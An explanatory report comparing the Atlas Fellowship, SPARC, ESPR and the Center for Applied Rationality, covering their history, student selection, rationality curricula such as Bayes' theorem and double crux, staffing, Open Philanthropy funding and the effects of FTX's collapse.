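# The Atlas Fellowship compared with SPARC, ESPR and the Center for Applied Rationality

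## How the four programs began and how they are related

The Atlas Fellowship was a scholarship and free residential program for talented high school students from around the world. It ran its first sessions in the summer of 2022 and closed in November 2023. Its subjects and format resembled those of two older camps, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) in California and the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR). Both camps developed in association with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs workshops mainly for adults. Atlas had its own founders and was never part of CFAR.

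Applied rationality links the four programs. It is a set of practical techniques, drawn from probability, decision theory and psychology, for forming accurate beliefs and making good decisions. For example, a student might attach a percentage to each of fifty guesses, then check whether about 80% of the guesses marked 80% came true. The rationalist community consists of the people and organisations who study and practise these techniques, many of them with links to the online forum LessWrong. It overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many people in both groups worry about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The one they mention most often in connection with these programs is advanced AI.

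### CFAR and SPARC

Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012, according to Wikipedia's *Center for Applied Rationality*. Rice and Naik, in *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, date its articles of incorporation to July 2011, under the name Feynman Foundation, and its renaming to July 2012. Salamon, who still leads the organisation, wrote in a fundraising post for CFAR in late 2025 that she had worked on it from 2012 to 2020 to give people concerned with AI risk a community where they would feel less isolated. CFAR's standard program was, and still is, a residential workshop of about four and a half days. Around 1,900 people have attended a CFAR program at least that long.

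SPARC held its first camp at the University of California, Berkeley, from 6 to 13 August 2012, within a month of CFAR's change of name. According to Critch's *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, the organisers by the second year were CFAR and two doctoral students, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, who had both competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. A former student wrote in *SPARC applications are now live* that people around CFAR originally wanted SPARC to interest mathematics students in effective altruism and in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The student added that the focus has since widened.

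SPARC was a joint effort from early on and had no legal entity of its own. CFAR, a registered charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing its money. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the main funder of all four programs in the period. In May 2016 its report *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* described a camp with no full-time staff, whose main organisers apart from Salamon worked on it unpaid. Open Philanthropy's grant would help SPARC hire a logistics manager, but that person would work for CFAR, and Open Philanthropy had doubts about CFAR's management.

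SPARC says it has run every year since 2012, and Critch confirms that 2012 was the first year. Rice and Naik list a camp every summer from 2012 to 2019, although their entry for 2018 records only a plan. For 2020 and later, including the pandemic summers, the only evidence of an unbroken run is SPARC's own statement. Open Philanthropy wrote in May 2016 that the camp had existed for three years. It was probably counting completed years, since four camps had taken place by then but fewer than four years had passed since the first.

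SPARC left CFAR's legal umbrella sometime between August 2022 and August 2024. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* shows that money for SPARC still went to CFAR at the earlier date, while Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* lists SPARC itself as the recipient at the later one. SPARC is now a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, in its own right.

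### From EuroSPARC to FABRIC

CFAR took the SPARC model to Europe in 2016 with EuroSPARC, an eight-day pilot for mathematically gifted high school students. It had ten instructors and roughly twenty places. Open Philanthropy thought the pilot was unlikely to happen that year without its grant, according to *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support*. For 2017, CFAR changed the name to ESPR and planned a two-week workshop for about 40 students aged 16 to 19, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality*. The 2017 camp and the next one took place in the United Kingdom.

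ESPR was the first of the two camps to leave CFAR. In its 2019 *May Newsletter*, CFAR announced that ESPR would become a separate organisation under Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who had been strategy director of the Czech EA association. CFAR said it made the change because it was confident that Kulveit could make the camp grow independently. According to ESPR's *FAQ*, operations moved that year to a new legal entity in Czechia. CFAR also promised in the newsletter to send a few staff as instructors to SPARC's 2019 camp, so for some years it sponsored SPARC, the older camp, while ESPR ran independently.

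Kulveit's team then branched out, and in 2023 it put its various camps under a single name, FABRIC. The organisation is a nonprofit in Prague. Besides ESPR it has run three sister programs:

- PAIR, the Program on AI and Reasoning, takes students aged 16 to 21 and has more technical and experimental content than ESPR. It was in its second year in 2024.
- ASPR, the Asian Spring Programme on Rationality, was FABRIC's first camp in Asia. FABRIC's *ASPR & WARP* advertised it for February 2024 in Taipei, and a second followed in Taoyuan, also in Taiwan, in February 2025.
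- WARP, the Wandering Applied Rationality Program, is a joint venture with SPARC that is meant to alternate between Europe and the United States. FABRIC scheduled it for Oxford in March and April 2024.

WARP is the only program on which the two former CFAR camps formally work together again. Its current status is unclear because FABRIC lists no WARP for 2025 or 2026, and no ASPR for 2026.

### Atlas

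Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and Sydney Von Arx announced the Atlas Fellowship on LessWrong on 3 April 2022. It offered a scholarship and an all-expenses-paid summer program to about 100 students aged 14 to 19, from any country (Atlas Fellowship, 2022). Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded the program.

Atlas shared the forum, the funder and much of the subject matter with the earlier programs, but it was set up through different institutions. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Atlas through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the EA movement, while SPARC's grants that year went through CFAR. Atlas then became a charity itself, and Open Philanthropy paid the next grant to it directly. PlainCharity's *Atlas Fellowship*, which draws on American tax records, dates the tax-exempt ruling to September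 2022. Lin's other work also points to a different background. Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship — 2022 Cohort* describes a range of projects to find and train talented people around the world, with a focus on India and China. On this evidence, Atlas looks like a talent search that adopted the rationality camp as its method.

Atlas took more students in its first year, 2022, than SPARC takes in three. The site that hosts Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023) lists four sessions in Berkeley that year (12–23 June, 3–14 July, 17–28 July and 14–25 August) and gives a total of five programs for 111 fellows from 18 countries. Cause IQ's *Atlas Fellowship*, a summary of the tax filing, places the fifth program in the United Kingdom and gives a total of 106 students, with 8 to 31 in each session.

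Individual Atlas sessions were close to the older camps in scale and length. They lasted eleven days. SPARC lasted eight days in 2012, then twelve or thirteen in the years after, before dropping to ten in 2019. ESPR's 2019 camp ran for eleven calendar days.

For 2023, Atlas planned two sessions in the San Francisco Bay Area, on 15–26 July and 8–19 August, for up to 100 fellows aged 13 to 19. It planned to add two more, on 6–17 November and 16–24 December, if it received enough strong applications. In November, Vollmer announced that there would be no further programs, citing funding, results and the staff's wish to work on AI safety. This rules out at least the December session.

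Other programs also tried to reach teenagers through effective altruism (EA) in 2022. Peter McIntyre announced Non-Trivial that July as an EA learning platform, according to the EA Forum's *Non-trivial* page. McIntyre's *Non-Trivial Fellowship* describes what it soon became, an eight-week online fellowship in which students aged 14 to 20 started their own research, policy or business projects. Because it is online, it can admit far more people than a camp can house. A short research course in February and March 2026 accepted 532 of 3,823 applicants, according to *Help us find and support the world's most talented*. Non-Trivial now appears to share a charity with Leaf, another program for teenagers. The Apollo Fellowship, a summer camp on EA ideas for competitive debaters in high school and the first year of college, was closer to Atlas in form. Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Fellowship — Effective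 Altruism Debate Camp* dates Open Philanthropy's support for it to July 2022. Neither Non-Trivial nor Apollo descends from CFAR, and both put choosing important problems ahead of training in how to think.

### Where they stand in 2026

In February 2020 Open Philanthropy made CFAR an exit grant, a last grant that gives an organisation time to replace a departing funder. In June, with the pandemic under way, CFAR went on what it called a sabbatical. When it announced new workshops in September 2025, it described the gap as about five years of hibernation. That is a slight overstatement, since CFAR's *November 2025 workshop pilot program* calls the November event its first mainline workshop (the standard introductory kind) since 2022. A second pilot followed near Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and in June CFAR scheduled another for 30 September to 4 October in the Bay Area. Full-time staff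 used to do most of the teaching, but all the instructors are now very part-time. CFAR has also asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, so that it doesn't look like the one official home of the subject.

SPARC and ESPR continued during CFAR's absence. SPARC announced its 2026 session for 22 July to 1 August at California State University East Bay. This overlapped with ESPR, which was set for 26 July to 5 August in Somerset, England. FABRIC advertised PAIR for late August in the same county. ESPR counts the 2026 camp as its ninth, so it has missed at least one summer since 2017, and two if the count includes EuroSPARC.

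The Atlas Fellowship has run no program since it closed, but its charity continued to exist. Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Inc* shows a tax filing for 2024, when the charity still held about $2.2 million.

The table gives each program's current or most recent format. SPARC selects by school year, so its ages in the table come from Borderless' *SPARC*, a listing for applicants.

| | CFAR | SPARC | ESPR | Atlas Fellowship |
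|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2012 (incorporated 2011) | 2012 | 2016, as EuroSPARC | 2022 |
| Legal home | Own US charity | CFAR at first; own US charity by August 2024 | CFAR until 2019; now FABRIC, a Czech nonprofit | First grant through the Centre for Effective Altruism; then own US charity |
| Place | Mostly the San Francisco Bay Area; Austin in January 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Somerset, England | Berkeley and the Bay Area; one UK session in 2022 |
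| Length | 4.5 days | 10–11 days | 10 days | 11 days |
| Ages | Mainly adults | High school to first year of university, usually 11th grade and up | 16–19 | 14–19 in 2022, 13–19 in 2023 |
| Cohort | About 25 | About 30 | About 30 | 8–31 a session; 106 or 111 in 2022 |
| Status in 2026 | Workshops again since November 2025 | Active; summer camp announced | Active; summer camp announced | Closed to students since November 2023 |

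## Choosing students, teaching them and finding staff

SPARC, ESPR and Atlas took teenagers of similar ages in groups of similar size. The two older camps, SPARC and ESPR, started by looking for mathematical talent, while Atlas designed its application to test reasoning and initiative directly.

### Selection

Atlas's application had three stages. In the Atlas Fellowship's 2023 timetable, the first was a form that took 30 to 60 minutes. Applicants who passed it spent two to five hours on written answers. A smaller group then had a 30-minute video interview, sometimes followed by more individual or group interviews. Completing every stage took between three and seven and a half hours. The 2022 process was nearly identical, and the Atlas Fellowship (2022) promised "No essays" in an outreach guide for partners.

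Atlas wanted fresh arguments and solutions to puzzles instead. One written question in 2023 asked whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy the taste of human food or the sound of human music. Nobody can look up the answer, so the assessors could judge only the argument. In 2022 the application also included an essay on AI risk. A fellow from that year recalled on the EA Forum that applicants had to analyse the essay and build a counterargument, and thought the scholarship gave them a good reason to do so carefully.

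Visitors to the website could start an application by solving a logic puzzle. Aisha analyses Brett's genes, Brett analyses Carmen's, and Carmen analyses Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius lack it, and Carmen's genes are unknown. Is anyone with gene A analysing the genes of someone without it? There are two cases:

- If Carmen has gene A, then Carmen, who has it, is analysing Darius, who lacks it.
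- If Carmen lacks gene A, then Brett, who has it, is analysing Carmen, who lacks it.

One of the two must hold, so the answer is yes, even though nobody can tell which pair makes it true. Aisha is a distraction, because she lacks the gene and analyses someone who has it, which is the wrong way round. It is tempting to answer that there isn't enough information, since the one fact that seems to matter is missing. The puzzle needs no mathematical training and tests whether a person works through both possibilities before giving up. But someone who guesses "yes" also gets it right, so the puzzle could be the first question in an application but could hardly decide the outcome.

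Atlas looked for four traits: intellectual ability, agency (starting and pursuing projects without being told to), curiosity, and an "affinity for truth", meaning a readiness to seek opposing evidence and change one's mind. It expected a promising applicant to have at least three. Signs of ability included olympiad medals, original research or an SAT score of 1500 out of 1600, but students without such credentials could show their ability by solving problems in the application. The website also had a second, more demanding list, probably a draft, since one entry still had placeholder text. It included a top-1,000 rank in India's entrance examination for engineering colleges and an interest in rationality and cognition.

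The Atlas Fellowship stressed when advertising its 2023 program that it did not select for "value alignment", which in EA circles means sharing the movement's goals. Some commenters on the EA Forum doubted that selection was that neutral. An Atlas finalist who had also attended a rationality camp argued that answers had to fit the assessors' way of thinking, and that elite schools teach students to write like that. Another commenter wanted evidence that fluency in EA language did not help applicants. The bias they described is plausible, but neither had data on who got in.

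In 2022, Atlas tried to widen its pool of applicants by offering $500 to anyone who nominated a student it then accepted. A LessWrong reader worried that the money would encourage glowing references for weak candidates. Atlas replied that nominations were only a way to spread the word and played no part in admissions. The offer may not have reached far beyond the usual networks, since the SPARC alum who started the EA Forum discussion believed that Atlas had found many fellows through olympiad communities. ESPR gets some referrals without paying for them. *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)*, a listing by Homerton College, Cambridge, includes recommendations from Cambridge students who attended the camp.

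SPARC initially drew on mathematics olympiads for its students, and Open Philanthropy noted in 2016 that many had scored near the top in American or international mathematics competitions. In *Teaching Today’s AI Students To Be Tomorrow’s Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018), SPARC's director, Yan Zhang, said that the most useful next thing for such students to learn is usually not more mathematics, and that many of them are weak at social skills and productive argument. SPARC therefore experimented with admitting excellent writers and original thinkers, and Zhang reported consistently good results. SPARC still admits olympiad competitors, and by its own count a recent group of about 30 included three who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

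SPARC asks for no grades, test scores or recommendation letters, according to Borderless. Applicants complete a written application, and the organisers hold a short interview only if they need one. Like SPARC, ESPR looks for mathematically talented students, and it also wants them to be keen to understand themselves and the world. FABRIC uses one application form for ESPR and PAIR, its camp on AI and reasoning, but a student can attend only one of the two.

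The calendars also differed. ESPR's applications for 2026 closed in January, and the team promised news by the end of March for a camp in late July. Atlas accepted late applications until 14 May 2023. It chose its fellows on 10 June and opened its first session on 15 July, so students from abroad had five weeks to arrange a visa.

CFAR's participants are mainly adults who want the training for themselves, and it does not run a talent search. It invited people who were unsure about its two pilot workshops to apply anyway, because applying was a good way to discuss them with its staff.

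### The shared techniques

All four programs treat beliefs as probabilities that should change with new evidence. SPARC teaches this in a class on "superforecasting", and Atlas taught it in lessons on what it called the Bayesian mindset. Critch's *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)* lists several questions behind CFAR's work, including whether cooperative games with intuitive Bayesian reasoning can make groups better at judging arguments.

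On the example day that ESPR publishes, the first class is on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The class applies it to medical tests. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of the people who have it but also gives a false alarm for 5% of those who don't. A student can find out what a positive result means by counting people:

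1. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 9,900 do not.
2. The test comes out positive for 90 of the 100 sick people.
3. It also comes out positive for 495 of the 9,900 healthy people.
4. Of the 585 people with a positive result, 90 are sick, which is about 15%.

Most people expect a figure much higher than 15%, because they look at the test's 90% detection rate and forget how rare the disease is. Of the 9,415 people who test negative, 10 are sick, or about 0.1%. The calculation is quicker with odds, which start at 1 to 99 for having the disease. A positive result is 18 times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one (90% divided by 5%), so the odds become 18 to 99, which is again a probability of about 15%. This multiplier measures the strength of the evidence, and a student can multiply odds in the same way for a rumour or an exam result.

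Another common technique is the Fermi estimate, in which a student breaks an unknown quantity into factors that are easier to guess. To estimate the number of piano tuners in a city, for example, one can start from its population, the share of homes with a piano and the number of pianos one tuner can service in a year. Atlas taught Fermi estimates in its core program, and SPARC holds a contest in them called the Fermithon.

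The camps also train students to notice things. SPARC has a class on noticing, which it describes as a mindfulness practice. ESPR sends students on a "boggle walk" to look for things they have never thought about, such as what discoloured a wall or how people learned to mass-produce chairs. Atlas taught "noticing confusion", the habit of treating a faint sense that something doesn't fit as a sign that one of your beliefs may be wrong.

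Double crux is a method for disagreements. CFAR introduced it as one of its newer concepts and wrote that it had forced a re-examination of much of the curriculum. A crux is a belief that would change your mind about the disputed question if you turned out to be wrong about it. Imagine two students who disagree about whether their school should start an hour later:

1. They agree to find out who is right instead of trying to win, and make the claim concrete: the school should open at 9:30 instead of 8:30.
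2. Each of them looks for a crux. The first supports the change because she thinks pupils would sleep longer. The second opposes it because he thinks they would only go to bed later.
3. They check that the crux works in both directions. She would drop the idea if pupils slept no longer, and he would accept it if they did.
4. They now disagree about hours of sleep, which a short trial could measure.

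In real arguments, often one person has a clear crux and the other has none, or someone's view rests on several reasons, none of them decisive. Looking for cruxes can still help, because it moves the discussion from a general position to something both people can check. Atlas listed finding cruxes among the everyday techniques it wanted fellows to use.

ESPR and SPARC both offer a class called "Statistical street fighting", which is the clearest sign of a common curriculum. The class teaches students how people can mislead with statistics without saying anything false, and how to catch them with basic arithmetic.

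The teaching format is similar too. According to SPARC's *Student life*, classes have six to eight students and consist mostly of discussion. Most classes at CFAR's new workshops have about eight participants. SPARC schedules three seminars in the morning, electives and activities in the afternoon, and a speaker in the evening. In 2017 it made half of all classes optional, and students still filled them. ESPR's classes are optional, and students control the agenda on the last day. ESPR reports that its alumni consistently value the other participants and the atmosphere above the classes. Copying the syllabus alone would therefore probably not reproduce these programs.

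### Where the curricula differ

The table compares the subjects taught, using CFAR's announcement of its autumn 2026 workshop, SPARC's and ESPR's descriptions of their current programs, and Atlas's plan for 2023. None of the lists is complete.

| | CFAR | SPARC | ESPR | Atlas Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and acting | Trigger-action plans, Inner Simulator, Goal Factoring, Resolve Cycles | Estimation, causal inference, agency | Argumentation, cognitive science | Epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs), agency, integrity |
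| Technical subjects | None named | Markets, statistics, topology, type theory | Game theory, cryptography, mathematical logic | Markets, mathematical modelling; game theory as an elective |
| AI | None named | AI literacy with an emphasis on safety | AI evaluation | Machine learning and AI risk, as electives |
| Large-scale problems | None named | None named | None named | Global poverty and climate change, as electives |

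CFAR's classes mostly teach people to carry out their own plans. A trigger-action plan ties a specific cue to a specific action, such as seeing the lift and taking the stairs. With the Inner Simulator, participants imagine that a plan has failed and see whether they feel surprised. In Goal Factoring, they split an activity into the aims it serves and look for a better way to meet each one. In a Resolve Cycle, they set a timer for a few minutes and try to solve a problem outright before it rings. The second half of the autumn workshop was for fitting such skills into everyday life. The closest match at ESPR is the class "What's stopping you", in which students look for the bottleneck that keeps them from an ambitious goal.

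ESPR and SPARC both add university-level mathematics, but ESPR focuses more on logic and cryptography, and SPARC more on data and markets. SPARC also teaches negotiation and improvised comedy, partly to make up for the social weaknesses that Zhang described.

Atlas's core program also covered markets, and Ricki Heicklen, a former Jane Street trader, taught trading there. She told McKenzie in *How the Smart Money teaches trading with Ricki Heicklen* that the idea she puts first is adverse selection, meaning that if someone is willing to trade with you, the trade is probably worse for you than it looked. In a later interview she compared it to an empty parking space on a crowded street. The space usually turns out to have a fire hydrant beside it, because otherwise another driver would have taken it.

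Atlas planned to make betting part of daily life in 2022. *Ross Atlas Fellowship*, a set of planning notes by the prediction market company Manifold, describes an internal currency called clips. Fellows would earn clips by solving puzzles and completing daily challenges, and could not bet real dollars. On the third day they would learn about prediction markets, in which people trade on whether an event will happen and the price estimates its probability. They would then practise on questions such as whether dinner would arrive on time. These were only plans, but one fellow later recalled finding arbitrages in prediction markets, so at least that part took place.

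Atlas went furthest beyond the camp model in its attention to world problems and to what fellows did next. It called itself inspired by rationality and EA but wanted to go beyond both communities. It told a progress studies forum that some of its content came from that field, which examines why technology and living standards improve. After the residential program, fellows could apply for seed money for a start-up or join eight-week projects, for example modelling infectious diseases with guidance from a professor. SPARC does some of this on a smaller scale. It encourages students to do projects at camp, where one group built a zip line to deliver food between buildings, and it has helped alumni run mathematics competitions at their colleges.

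### How much AI each program teaches

SPARC has taught AI for at least a decade. In 2016 and 2017 it held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk, according to Davey. Jacob Steinhardt taught machine learning, John Schulman taught optimisation, and Paul Christiano's contributions included a class called "Irresponsible Futurism". In its 2026 funding request, SPARC lists AI literacy as one of four main skills. Its AI safety teachers have worked at MATS and BlueDot, which train people to work in AI safety.

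SPARC's accounts of its purpose vary somewhat. In its 2015 proposal to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, SPARC described AI safety research as "a primary consideration" in the career advice it would give students. Three years later Zhang told Davey that the camp discussed EA without pushing students to join, and Davey added that its instructors did not push them towards AI either. Both accounts can be true, since the camp could discuss a career without pressing students to choose it, but the proposal shows that the organisers had a preferred direction.

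ESPR now leaves most AI teaching to its sister camp, PAIR. In 2018 Davey described ESPR as explicitly focused on AI risk. That description no longer fits, since AI evaluation is one of six subjects for 2026 and the example day has no class on AI. At PAIR, students learn how current AI systems work and compare them with mathematical theories of the human mind, according to FABRIC's *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026*.

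Atlas announced a special focus on AI for 2023 but offered machine learning and AI risk as electives, so fellows could presumably choose how much of either to take. CFAR lists no AI class among its classics, although concern about AI risk was part of the reason it existed.

### Staff

CFAR and SPARC shared people from the start. Open Philanthropy listed five key organisers of SPARC in 2016, the same five whom Davey names as its founders. Three of them had posts at CFAR, Anna Salamon as executive director and Andrew Critch and Zhang as curriculum consultants. Christiano was SPARC's program manager.

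Zhang is the strongest personal link between the older programs. He still directs SPARC alongside his job as a mathematics professor at San Jose State University, and he is a senior adviser to ESPR. Elizabeth Garrett, an ESPR instructor, used to teach, develop curriculum and manage projects at CFAR, according to ESPR.

FABRIC's camps draw largely on the same pool of staff. Jan Kulveit, Mihály Barasz, Tomáš Gavenčiak, Anna Gajdová, Damon Sasi and Neel Nanda appear on the staff lists of both ESPR and PAIR. Most of the instructors have careers elsewhere. For example, Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, and Sasi is a family therapist.

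Heicklen is the only Atlas instructor the available sources clearly identify. She described her work there to McKenzie in *Think like a trader, with Ricki Heicklen*. No source places her at CFAR, SPARC or ESPR. Like her, SPARC's markets teacher is a former Jane Street trader, but SPARC does not name them. Sasi's biography mentions more than a dozen rationality workshops and summer programs without listing them. One identified instructor is too few to show whether Atlas shared teachers with the older programs or found its own.

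Former students have joined the staff of all three youth programs. Ofer Grossman, the SPARC alum who suggested making classes optional, had joined its staff by 2018. Stag Lynn attended the first European camp in 2016 and worked at ESPR from 2017 to 2021. Within weeks of its first session in 2022, Atlas hired a fellow as a junior counselor to teach at the last two sessions of the summer.

That counselor was an employee, whereas SPARC in 2016 relied mostly on volunteers. Volunteering lets a small camp attract people it could not afford to hire, but volunteers can spare only a few weeks a year and may leave. Open Philanthropy hoped that its 2016 grant would make SPARC depend less on its main volunteers. Ten years later, SPARC still thought the camp would most likely end because its instructor team left, though it did not expect this within the next few years. Atlas held four sessions in Berkeley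 in one summer, which would have been hard to staff with people on holiday from other jobs.

Atlas lost its founding team quickly. Sydney Von Arx left in mid-December 2022, according to the former junior counselor. When Jonas Vollmer closed the program eleven months later, he and other staff planned to move into AI safety. The sources on Atlas do not record which jobs they took, or what Ashley Lin, the third founder, did after leaving.

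## Who paid, and what a place cost

SPARC, ESPR and Atlas were all free for students, so they depended on donors. Open Philanthropy gave the four programs about $18.5 million between 2016 and 2024. Nearly half of that went to Atlas, in three grants made within about thirteen months.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

The table lists the grants to the three youth programs. Open Philanthropy publishes the amounts of the Atlas grants, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026) dates the last of them to April 2023.

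| Program | Date | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | May 2016 | $304,000 | Two years |
| SPARC | 2018 | $560,000 | Two years |
| SPARC | August 2022 | $700,000 | Two years |
| SPARC | August 2024 | $180,000 | Exit grant |
| ESPR | 2016 | $120,000 | EuroSPARC pilot, part of a larger grant to CFAR |
| ESPR | May 2017 | $340,000 | Two years |
| ESPR | 2019 | $510,000 | Two years |
| ESPR | 2022 | $4,715,000 | |
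| Atlas | March 2022 | $5,000,000 | Summer program and scholarships |
| Atlas | December 2022 | $1,800,000 | General support |
| Atlas | April 2023 | $2,000,000 | General support |

ESPR's 2022 grant was nine times as large as its previous one. Over the next two years ESPR's team launched new camps in Europe and Asia, so the money probably paid for much more than ESPR.

CFAR also received about $2.3 million for its own work: $915,000 in 2016, $1 million in January 2018 and the $375,000 exit grant in 2020. The 2016 grant included $100,000 for scholarships to CFAR's workshops and $360,000 a year for organisational improvements such as higher salaries and outsourced accounting.

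### Why Open Philanthropy gave, and what worried it

Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning most fully in the account it published with its 2016 grant to SPARC. It thought highly of several instructors and considered the students unusually talented. It hoped some of the students would become interested in effective altruism and the risks of advanced AI, and so in causes it was likely to support. It also wanted to relieve the organisers of logistics, because it considered some of their other work important.

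Open Philanthropy admitted it could hardly measure SPARC's impact so far, because the camp was young and its students were still at school. It relied instead on its impressions of the instructors and on conversations with people who knew the camp.

SPARC was so small that the new logistics employee would cost slightly more per year than its entire 2015 budget of roughly $90,000. CFAR's own grant that year set aside $47,500 a year for half of the employee's salary and benefits, according to Open Philanthropy, and the SPARC grant covered the other half, for a total of about $95,000 a year. The employee was to spend only half their time on SPARC, and the funder's main reservation was that CFAR would supervise them.

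Open Philanthropy was blunter about CFAR itself, judging its management and operations "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees". It gave the money anyway because it shared CFAR's goals and believed the workshops had already drawn talented people into work on AI risk. One of its examples was a summer program that had recruited researchers for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. By the time Open Philanthropy published its reasons, it had finished evaluating MIRI and thought such recruitment much less valuable than before.

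Two years later, CFAR had largely met its targets for organisational improvement, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)*. From then on, Open Philanthropy would judge CFAR mainly by evidence that its programs led people into better careers, and the next grant was the exit grant.

Open Philanthropy's reasons for supporting the camps changed little over the years. It expected ESPR to turn students towards problems it considered important. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy thought in 2022 that SPARC could encourage work related to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. For Atlas, the stated aim was to help students pursue "highly impactful careers" and to enlarge the community working on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy explained its $5 million grant to Atlas in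 three sentences, whereas its explanation of SPARC's $304,000 had run to several pages. For the December 2022 grant, it also described Atlas as applied research into running large-scale talent searches and scholarships, which is a reason to fund an expensive first attempt if someone measures the results.

### The other funders

The Future of Life Institute gave SPARC a three-year grant in 2015, worth about $30,000 a year in 2016 and 2017. SPARC was the teenagers' version of CFAR's rationality workshops, which Open Philanthropy believed had played a significant part in the institute's founding.

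SPARC also had corporate sponsors from early on. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the organisers, raised the money and expected it to reach the low tens of thousands of dollars a year. Sponsorship now covers most or all of the budget. In its 2026 funding request, SPARC reports $120,000 from quantitative trading firms, which trade using mathematical models, and asks for other donors so that these firms will not be its only sponsors. The firms have an obvious interest in the camp because they hire people with the same mathematical talent that SPARC looks for. Anyone copying this arrangement should expect sponsors to care more about mathematical ability than about the career choices Open Philanthropy hoped to influence.

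The European camps found a different replacement. ESPR credits a grant from Carina Initiatives with keeping FABRIC's programs free for students from all over the world. Carina Initiatives is a philanthropy that aims to bring more American children to the frontiers of science and technology through mathematics. FABRIC, a Prague charity with camps in England, is therefore a slightly surprising choice, though its work fits Carina's interest in mathematical talent.

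Tax records for Atlas are more confusing, because large donors often pay through intermediary charities. Grantable lists $3.8 million from the National Philanthropic Trust in 2023. This is exactly the sum of Open Philanthropy's second and third grants, so the trust probably passed them on. Adding the trust's money to Open Philanthropy's would then count it twice. Another $4.1 million came through a charity called Factor Philanthropy, and it is unclear whose money that was.

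### What the collapse of FTX meant

By July 2022 the FTX Future Fund had matched Open Philanthropy's first $5 million for Atlas, according to the EA Forum. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November that year. Its lawyers then tried to recover money it had given away, to repay its creditors. American law allows this in some cases even if the recipient did nothing wrong and has spent the money.

FTX's claim to money meant for Atlas was settled through Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that FTX had asked a Delaware judge to approve a settlement with the charity's American arm for the full amount that arm had received from FTX in 2022. Habryka drew attention to the court filing in *Habryka's Quick takes*, where a reader found that $2.5 million of the money had been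 meant for Atlas. Effective Ventures replied that it had already secured the funds for the settlement and that none of its projects would have to contribute. Another commenter said this meant Atlas would have no shortfall. The American and British arms have since paid the FTX estate a total of about $26.8 million.

Atlas therefore doesn't seem to have lost money it already had. But only half of the $5 million award appears in that account of the court papers, and it is unclear whether FTX ever paid the rest. Atlas did lose one of its two founding funders. Open Philanthropy made its second grant a month after the bankruptcy, and when Atlas closed a year later, it gave funding as one of the reasons.

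FTX sued CFAR on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The suit also named Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and had CFAR as its fiscal sponsor, and a Lightcone company that owned property. Lightcone wrote that it had received around $4 million in grants from FTX and had spent almost all of it before FTX collapsed, mainly on its offices, LessWrong and a related forum on AI alignment. It said that FTX had rejected its offer of a large share of its remaining assets without making a counteroffer. Lightcone has since referred to a settlement with the FTX estate, which donors helped it pay.

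Nothing in this account suggests that the disputed money went to CFAR's workshops or to SPARC. CFAR was exposed because it was legally responsible for a project it sponsored. Sponsored projects are also at risk, because a claim against the sponsor can threaten the money it holds for all of them. SPARC's money still went to CFAR in August 2022, so the camp faced this risk and had a good reason to form a separate charity, whether or not that was why it left.

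FTX's deadline for new claims against grant recipients passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Recipients that FTX had not sued by then should be safe, unless they had agreed to extend the deadline.

### The cost of a place

SPARC costs $100,000–150,000 a year for about 30 students, or $3,300–5,000 each. The early European camps were similarly cheap. EuroSPARC's $120,000 for about 20 students, which included instructor pay and a reserve, comes to $6,000 each. ESPR's 2017 grant came to $170,000 a year for about 40 students, or $4,250 each if it covered the whole cost.

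SPARC's figure may understate what a new program would cost. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant provided $350,000 a year, more than twice what the camp now says it costs. Some earlier funding had paid for alumni events and cash reserves, and this grant may have done the same. SPARC's organisers also used to work mostly unpaid, and a program without such volunteers would have to pay staff.

Atlas was in another price range. The SPARC alum who questioned its funding on the EA Forum estimated $80,000–90,000 per fellow in 2022. The estimate started from the promised awards:

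- $50,000 for each of 100 fellows, or $5 million
- $12,000 for each of 20 fellows in a separate Indian program, or $240,000
- $1,000 for each of 500 finalists, or $500,000
- $1 million for a fund to support students' projects

This adds up to $6.74 million before any spending on instructors, the venue or travel.

The tax filings provide a check on the estimate. Atlas spent $3.53 million in 2022, according to Cause IQ, and Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, another summary of the filings, attributes $2.9 million of this to the residential programs. The programs cost about $27,000 per student if Atlas had 106 students that year, or $26,000 if it had 111. Total spending was $32,000–33,000 per student.

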